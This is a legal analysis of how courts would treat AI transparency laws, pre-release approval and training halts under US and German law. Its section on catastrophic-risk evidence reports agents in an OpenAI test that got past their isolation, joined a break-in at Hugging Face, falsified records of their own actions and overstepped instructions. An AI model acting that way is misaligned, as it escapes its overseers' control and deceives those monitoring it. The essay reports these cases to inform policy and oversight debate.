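The climate ruling is more worrying for laws that make companies write about the dangers of AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they do to prevent one. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must also publish a summary of their assessment of these risks. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

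Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad win for xAI could also undermine these two laws and Illinois' SB 315. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI regulation, compared the lawsuit to an existential risk, with a low probability but tremendous consequences. A win on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less. Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

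No court is known to have ruled on SB 53 or RAISE. The table shows how each required statement would probably fare under each standard a court might apply.

| Required statement | Factual and uncontroversial (*Zauderer*) | Commercial (*Central Hudson*) | Fully protected (strict scrutiny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data (AB 2013) | Upheld | Probably upheld | Probably struck down |
| Incident reports (SB 53, RAISE) | Upheld | Upheld | Could survive |
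| Safety framework (SB 53, RAISE) | Upheld | Probably upheld | Doubtful |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Upheld | Doubtful | Probably struck down |

*Zauderer* is the standard least likely to apply to a risk assessment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit has since gone further. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how courts struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could kill large numbers of people.

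California could reply that SB 53 requires no warning. Developers write their own assessments and may conclude that the danger is negligible. This distinguishes SB 53 from a law requiring a cancer label, but companies could also write their own climate-risk reports, and the Ninth Circuit still objected to the questions they had to answer.

In two 2024 rulings, the Ninth Circuit blocked California requirements for businesses to produce reports. One made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and similar content, and the other made online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. The court held in both cases that the state was making businesses give opinions, and applied strict scrutiny. In the social media case, however, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish moderation policies they already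 have. A developer's safety framework is partly a document of this kind, so a requirement to publish one has better prospects in court than a requirement to write a risk assessment.

California would have to connect the assessment to a transaction for courts to treat it as commercial speech. Businesses that build products on a model may want to know how easily it could help an attacker, and investors may want to know about liability. But the law exists largely to protect bystanders, since most people who would die in an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, and courts in the commercial speech cases consider what buyers and investors need to know. California has a better argument based on the Ninth Circuit's comparison of emissions figures to product warnings. A developer's assessment concerns its own product, whereas the climate-risk reports were about how outside changes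 would affect the company.

Few judges applying strict scrutiny would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the state would have difficulty showing that its law is narrowly tailored. In the climate case, the majority said that California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly. A developer could make the same points about AI, since several companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The state would answer that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and that companies can withdraw or weaken a voluntary framework at any time.

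Direct regulation would often burden a developer more than a duty to report, and in the example based on Alexy's formula, the disclosure duty needed the least evidence. In the case about modified crops, German judges also accepted transparency as an aim in its own right. US courts might apply only rational-basis review to a rule about how companies test or secure their models, because it regulates conduct, but could apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to write about the same risks. Bernal noted that consumers' curiosity alone is generally not enough to justify a disclosure law.

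The American approach protects a company's interest in not being forced to take a public position on a disputed question, which the German comparison can miss. A company that has to tell the public how its product might cause a disaster must take such a position, in terms the legislature chose, rather than just hand over records. Opponents can then use its words against it. But a state that cannot require such a statement may know too little to choose between a mild rule and a severe one.

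Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A law drafted this way could require developers to publish which dangerous abilities they tested for, how they ran the tests, and what they found. Incident reports fit this advice well because they describe something that has happened. The approach is less useful for a catastrophe without precedent. Test results may show that a model can find flaws in software, but somebody still has to judge whether this could lead to thousands of deaths. As a harm becomes more speculative, any useful statement about it becomes more a matter of opinion, which makes it harder for a state to require.

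New York may find it easier than California to defend its law. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, does not have to follow the Ninth, and it has read *Zauderer* more broadly. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants must post calorie counts, although the rule was not aimed only at preventing deception. But calorie counts are measurements, so the case supports RAISE's requirement to report incidents more than its requirements to make predictions.

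### Two cases without an answer

Other challenges have not resolved the main constitutional questions. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI filed a complaint against it on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Later that month, the court halted enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state. Because both sides agreed to the halt, it is not evidence either way on whether the law violated the First Amendment.

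Minnesota banned tools that turn a photograph of a real person into a realistic nude image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect and almost three months after it became law. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department supported the company. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company appealed the same day.

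That may not be the latest development. *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported on 6 October that xAI had blocked enforcement. But it says xAI succeeded before the law took effect, which does not match the court record.

The refusal was not a finding that the ban is constitutional. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) describes the law as too broad, though it shows little sympathy for the company or for such tools. The case shows that timing can decide a request for emergency relief. A developer that wanted to stop a law on frontier models would have to sue soon after the governor signed it, perhaps before the state had explained exactly what the law required.

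### AI output as speech

In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2839 under the First Amendment. The law restricted materially deceptive content about candidates in the months around an election and required parodies to carry a label. The case involved Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign advertisement. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content. California had a strong interest in fair elections, but he thought it could rely on narrower measures and on other people to answer false videos.

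The harm in that case was plausible, since a convincing fake released shortly before a vote could mislead people before anyone corrected it. The law still failed because it covered too much political speech. A state that feared AI-generated propaganda on a much larger scale would have a stronger interest in regulating it but would face the same problem with tailoring.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the Supreme Court made it harder for states to avoid strict scrutiny. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law, and the state defended it as a regulation of medical treatment. The Court held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech based on viewpoint and required strict scrutiny. Colorado could not lower the standard by classifying her speech as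 treatment, even though major medical organisations consider the practice harmful.

If a state banned chatbots from giving a certain kind of advice, a developer could cite *Chiles* against the claim that the law only regulates a product or service. But Chiles was a person expressing her own views, and Kohls chose what to say in his video. Neither case settles whether the First Amendment protects words that a model produces and no person has written or read in advance.

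A trial court in Florida came closer to that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She allowed product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

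Later cases have left open whether AI output is protected speech. Bernal's ruling on training data concerned statements by xAI itself, and he found no attempt to control Grok's output. The Minnesota court could address delay and irreparable harm without deciding whether an image generator's output is protected. Conway's position is more cautious than either view in the scholarly debate. She did not say that output can never be speech, and a company with a better argument or a fuller record might persuade her.

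For catastrophic risk, whether model output counts as speech would matter most if a state made developers prevent their models from explaining how to build a biological weapon. As with limits on model weights, a court would review such a law much more strictly if it regarded the output as speech. The state could then cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. A developer whose model reveals a dangerous method despite its safeguards does not intend this, so the state would need another reason to hold it responsible.

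## Approval before release and a halt to training under each test

State laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish and report information. Two bills in Congress would go further and let federal officials keep a finished model off the market or limit how fast a company develops the next one. No court has ruled on either kind of restriction, so lawyers can only reason from rulings about reactors, crops, curfews and newspapers.

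### Two bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company could not release an advanced model without approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and independent organisations would do the testing.

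The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The draft does not itself halt training, but a strict enough bound would.

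Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), reserves this power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and promises due process.

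### The evidence on catastrophic risk

A legislature would probably begin with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other during a hacking test found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, in which many of them had mistakenly been given unsolvable tasks. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated.

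The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate, deceive and break into other people's computers without being told to, but it is not evidence that they seek power for its own sake. METR (2026) had reported in June that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions on hard tasks, but that it knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

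In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. The three METR researchers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

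A developer would cite the conclusion that the risk is low. The state would respond that if the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, training a more capable model weakens that protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR reached a similar conclusion about AI systems that do AI research, which could speed up development until people can no longer check it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted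 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. Another group in the survey, asked only about such outcomes caused by people losing control of AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. Yet loss of control is just one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the chance of its doing so cannot be higher than the overall chance. A court should therefore treat such figures as evidence that many experts take the danger seriously,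 not as measurements of it.

The experts' interests also differ from those of the physicists at CERN, who critics worried had a stake in finding their own experiment safe. AI executives are warning about a product they sell, which makes their warnings more credible, although a warning can also advertise the product's power or build support for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The executives' assurances about current models deserve the same scrutiny that Johnson wanted for CERN's assurances.

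*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against drastic measures. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They think companies can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limited access. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, and fear that licensing would concentrate AI in a few hands. In a separate essay, they reject estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy because forecasters have no record of similar events and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk.

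Both sides can cite the July break-in. The agents communicated through a shared software repository that nobody had designed to keep its users apart, and a company can fix such a flaw with ordinary security work. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had not done that work.

### Is the warning substantiated?

Under the CERN order, someone who wants to force the state to act must set out a coherent course of events that others can test. A legislature that acts on its own initiative needs less, as the judgment on modified crops shows, but a developer could hardly dismiss a warning that met this standard as mere conjecture. The evidence for a catastrophe caused by AI agents is uneven:

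| Step towards a catastrophe | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents act outside the limits developers set | Observed repeatedly |
| Many agents cooperate without permission | Observed in July 2026 |
| Agents deceive the people who monitor them | Observed, with tampering on a small scale |
| Agents try to gain lasting power | No egregious case known to METR in June outside artificial scenarios |
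| Agents cause mass deaths | Not observed; METR and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk from the July models low |

The warning about AI is stronger than the complaint about black holes. Many respected researchers share it, it contradicts no established science, and several of its steps can be tested separately. Sceptics have arguments that a catastrophe is unlikely, but no evidence comparable to the billions of years in which cosmic rays had collided harmlessly with the atmosphere.

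The last two steps are the weak ones. Accounts of how AI could cause mass deaths usually involve an engineered disease, an attack on vital infrastructure or a gradual takeover, and nobody has observed a model carry out any of these on its own. Sceptics could add that the warning can never be proved wrong, because its supporters can always say that the next model will have the missing ability. The German judges distrusted warnings whose supporters could adjust them in this way. Supporters would have to say in advance which test results would lower their estimate of the danger and which would raise it.

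A German court would probably consider the warning substantiated for models far more capable than today's, but not for those already on the market. This favours a rule that requires each new model to be examined over one that treats every new model as dangerous.

### Would the work move abroad?

Germany probably could not adopt an approval requirement on its own. Under the AI Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. Germany might argue that a halt to training falls outside the Act, which exempts much research before release, but approval before release would need a new EU law. The Federal Constitutional Court has said since 2019 that it applies the EU's Charter instead of German rights where EU law leaves member states no discretion. Analysis under German rights would therefore matter most for a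 national rule on training.

The objection that work will move abroad is weak against approval, because the requirement would depend on where a company offers its model. A laboratory that moved to another country would still need approval to sell in the EU. The requirement would not stop people from downloading weights published elsewhere, but a measure only has to help to some degree.

A better objection to the suitability of approval is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a rule like MONITOR's, which applies before release, would have applied too late. Even SAFE's tests before internal use could not prevent an accident during such a test. A court would still find approval suitable, because it might keep a dangerous model from the public, but the state could not rely on the July incident alone to show how much approval would achieve.

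The objection is much stronger against a halt to training. Laboratories in other countries could keep training, and Chinese ones may be only a few months behind. If those laboratories were less careful, a long halt in the United States could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. A halt in Europe might hardly reduce the danger, because most of the companies that train the most capable models are American or Chinese.

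A state could draw on two German rulings to defend a halt that other countries do not join. In the nuclear exit case, the Federal Constitutional Court found it sufficient that closing German reactors reduced the risk inside Germany. In its climate order of March 2021, it held that the state cannot escape its responsibility for the climate by pointing to other countries' emissions, and that it must also seek international solutions. A government could argue that halting training at home makes an international agreement easier to negotiate, because other states have little reason to stop if it does not.

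The comparison with climate change is imperfect because every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air helps a little, whereas a halt achieves nothing if one reckless laboratory can cause the whole catastrophe. But nobody knows how rivals would react to a halt, so courts would probably leave that forecast to the legislature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so governments would have few companies to deal with. A developer challenging a halt would need evidence that the work was moving to less careful laboratories, not just the possibility that it might.

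### Would something milder do?

Other bills are milder. The original FRONTIER Act would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

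None of these clearly protects the public as well as approval does. An audit can reveal a danger without stopping the release. A switch helps only if somebody notices the danger in time, and Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI discovered the July break-in only days after it happened. Liability works badly for harms that no company could pay for.

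The developer has a better argument when it keeps the model on its own servers. The AI Act already lets the Commission order a withdrawal, which a company can carry out within hours. For hosted models, strict testing duties and a power of recall might therefore protect people nearly as well as approval. Recall is no use once a company has published the weights, so a legislature could require approval only for publishing them, or for hosted models that had failed particular tests.

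Developers could also quote Schiff (2026), who called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, three months before he introduced MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A court might wonder why Congress needed to require approval without first learning how well the auditors worked. Schiff could answer that an auditor without power over the release depends on the company to act on the auditor's findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and they could cite Anthropic's redactions as an example.

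A company might accept review but want the government to carry the burden of proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress for arguably making it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from officials who act on a hunch, but it also allows the sale of a model whose danger nobody understands. MONITOR would keep that model off the market. The two proposals therefore differ most when the evidence is poor, and a court that requires an alternative to be equally effective would not accept Anthropic's draft.

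A halt to training is harder to justify at this stage, because requiring approval before release is a milder measure. The state would have to argue that some dangers arise before there is anything to approve, as in July. Even then, it could first require secure testing facilities or use SAFE's power to demand "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, and then limit growth, which would still be milder than a halt. A court could reasonably expect CAISI to explain why each milder measure was not enough, though German judges would give the state the benefit of the doubt.

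Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but this carries legal risks. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of violating antitrust law, and possibly harming paying subscribers, by coordinating a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A statute that applied to every company would avoid this risk.

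### How heavy is the burden?

Approval would be a moderate burden if the regulator decided quickly and under known criteria. In the numerical example based on Alexy's formula, a licence needed plausible evidence. The evidence of late 2026 probably meets that standard for a catastrophe and exceeds it for serious cyberattacks. The German court's *Kalkar* decision also upheld licensing for reactors. EU judges accept approval schemes for services if companies know the criteria in advance and can appeal.

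Delay or a demand for absolute certainty could turn approval into something close to a ban. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that required testing before release works only as well as CAISI can keep pace with new models. An understaffed agency would either approve models with little scrutiny or hold them up until they were nearly out of date. No applicant could meet a demand for absolute certainty, and a German court could treat a licence with that condition as a barrier to entering the occupation that applicants cannot control.

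A general halt would seriously burden business and research. Companies would go on paying for data centres and staff, and scientists could not run the experiments that might show how larger models behave. Developers could also argue that a halt would itself lead to deaths, if better models help researchers find treatments sooner. The state would answer that this benefit is as uncertain as the catastrophe and that existing models can provide part of it. This answer is fair if the halt lasts a few months but weak if it lasts many years.

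Time limits reduce the burden of a restriction, as in the German curfew case, but how much depends on who must stop. If every company stops for three months, each keeps its position relative to its domestic competitors. An emergency order against one company can make it lose its lead permanently, even if the order lasts only a few weeks. A temporary limit on growth also has lasting effects, because a company that grows more slowly for two years does not recover the lost growth when the limit expires.

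An automatic end date also forces the state to re-examine the evidence. By contrast, the bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September would ban artificial superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban makes no provision for the review that German judges expect when the evidence changes, though defenders could say that this ban is narrower than a halt because it would not restrict ordinary AI.

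On the 2026 evidence, a German court would probably uphold a short emergency halt after a specific finding of danger, but not an open-ended halt for the whole industry. It might also settle for a narrower remedy, such as compensation for companies that had begun a lawful training run. EU judges could be more lenient, since they upheld a complete ban in *Pfizer* despite incomplete evidence. But *Pfizer* was about farm policy and lost sales. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice reduced the lawmakers' discretion because storing everyone's phone and internet records interfered so seriously with privacy. A developer would argue that stopping research calls for the same strictness.

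### Is training speech?

In the United States, the answer depends first on whether training is conduct or speech. The argument that it is conduct is that nobody communicates with anyone during a training run. A data centre uses electricity to adjust billions of numbers, and a limit on computing power applies whether the model will write poems or control a factory. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because customers used it for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the First Amendment did not apply because the state was responding to conduct that expressed nothing. On this view, courts would apply rational-basis review to a training limit, and the government would easily satisfy it.

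The argument that these restrictions limit speech starts from the protection courts have given to the means of producing it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink, although neither is speech. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects making an audio recording, because people could not share recordings if the state could forbid them to make any. A developer would argue that a model is also a means of producing text, and that it needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink. Minnesota's tax exempted the first $100,000 worth of paper and ink each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. Rules for frontier models likewise apply to only a few companies.

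The analogy is imperfect because paper and ink were dangerous to nobody, and the Court saw no reason to tax newspapers differently from other businesses. A legislature that limits frontier training can point to the models' ability to act, and in *Turner* the Court accepted different treatment of a medium when a special characteristic of that medium justified it. The argument that the law regulates conduct rather than speech is therefore stronger for a limit on computing power than for a tax on paper and ink. If a court did find some burden on speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The break-ins would help Congress meet that standard if it cited the risk of cyberattacks, but not if it cited the risk of extinction.

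A limit on capabilities is more open to constitutional challenge, because CAISI would have to choose which capabilities count. Limiting a model's ability to break into computers would regulate what the model does. But if CAISI limited how persuasively a model could write about politics, it would be regulating content, and courts would probably apply strict scrutiny.

A developer might do better with an argument unrelated to speech. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress before making decisions of vast economic and political significance. Power to set "bounds" on growth may not clearly include power to stop it. Congress could remove this doubt by stating in the statute that the agency may stop growth.

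In property disputes, American courts also consider how long a restriction lasts. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, though it suggested that bans longer than a year might deserve special scepticism. To defend emergency orders, the government could cite *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which allowed officials to stop dangerous mining at once if the company could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Unlike an unstable slope, which an inspector can see, the danger from a model may appear only in test results that experts interpret differently.

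### Is approval a prior restraint?

Approval before release looks like the licensing of encryption software that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected in *Bernstein*. A developer must wait for an official's permission to publish a model, and the official may refuse because of what the model could tell people. If the First Amendment protects the model or its output, that is a prior restraint. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and bear the burden of proof. MONITOR's basic rule, that nobody may release a model until the regulator approves it, would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

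The government would compare approval to the licensing of medicines and aircraft. A drug company may publish all its research on a new drug but may not sell the drug without approval. A developer could likewise describe its model freely while waiting for approval. If the regulator tested only what the model could do, such as whether it escaped from a secure environment, its decision would not depend on any idea the model expressed. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a permit scheme that ignores content needs only clear standards and access to the courts, and officials need not go to court themselves.

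The government has the better argument when it regulates hosted agents that act on computers, and a court would probably apply rational-basis review or intermediate scrutiny. As with limits on publishing weights, the developer's argument is strongest where the regulator fears what users might learn. Congress could address harmful actions and harmful information in separate provisions, so that a court could strike down a rule on what models may say and leave the testing of agents in place.

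A statute might give companies more protection than they have now. If the administration already holds back models informally, as VandeHei reports, a developer has no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal. MONITOR would at least turn such pressure into decisions that a court could review.

### Must the state restrict AI?

People who fear a catastrophe might ask the courts to order the state to act. In Germany they could invoke the duty to protect, but they would have to show that the state had done nothing or that its measures were completely inadequate. The AI Act makes this difficult, because it already requires frontier developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A claim would have better prospects if the German state itself helped to train a model and experts could not rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, since the CERN order is stricter when the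 state takes part.

The European Court of Human Rights might also hear such a claim. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), it held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt an adequate framework against climate change. That ruling relied on decades of scientific work that governments had endorsed. The evidence on AI catastrophe has no comparable backing, and nobody can say how far training would have to be cut to make people safe.

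American constitutional law gives such claimants almost nothing. Joshua DeShaney was four years old when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received repeated reports of abuse and recorded their suspicions, but left him with his father. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated his constitutional rights, because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids the state to take life or liberty without due process but does not oblige it to protect people from each other. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that a state can do harm by failing to act when it has set up a child protection service and so led everyone else to leave suspected abuse to it.

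The Constitution did not oblige officials to help a particular child they knew was in danger, so it is very unlikely to oblige Congress to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. The Court recognised a duty to protect people in the state's custody, and many appeals courts extend that duty to cases in which officials themselves created the danger. A government that gave a dangerous model to careless users might come close to such a case, but courts usually require a threat to identifiable people. The American state may therefore restrict AI based on a prediction that satisfies the relevant tier of scrutiny, but it may also ignore a warning that would oblige a German government to respond.

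Opponents of frontier AI have turned to business law instead. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits cite recent cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own statements that AI might one day destroy humanity.

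The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The practices the complaint calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had responded and no court had ruled when that report appeared the next day.

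The choice of law avoids *DeShaney* because the plaintiffs accuse companies and ask nothing of the government. They must still show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by counting staff time diverted from other work to respond to the challenged practice. The plaintiffs also need a reason to call frontier development unlawful or unfair when no statute forbids it. The companies' own warnings help the plaintiffs, since a business that describes its product as a possible threat to humanity will struggle to dismiss that fear as absurd. But California judges may decline such cases if a ruling would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze on an industry that Congress is debating how to regulate could easily count as such policy.

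The First Amendment would apply even to an injunction won under state law, because a court order is an act of the state. Under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), an injunction that restricts speech without regard to content may burden no more speech than necessary. The companies would argue that an order against all new models burdens far more. That argument would fail for training if the judge treated training as conduct rather than speech, but it might still protect the release of a finished model.
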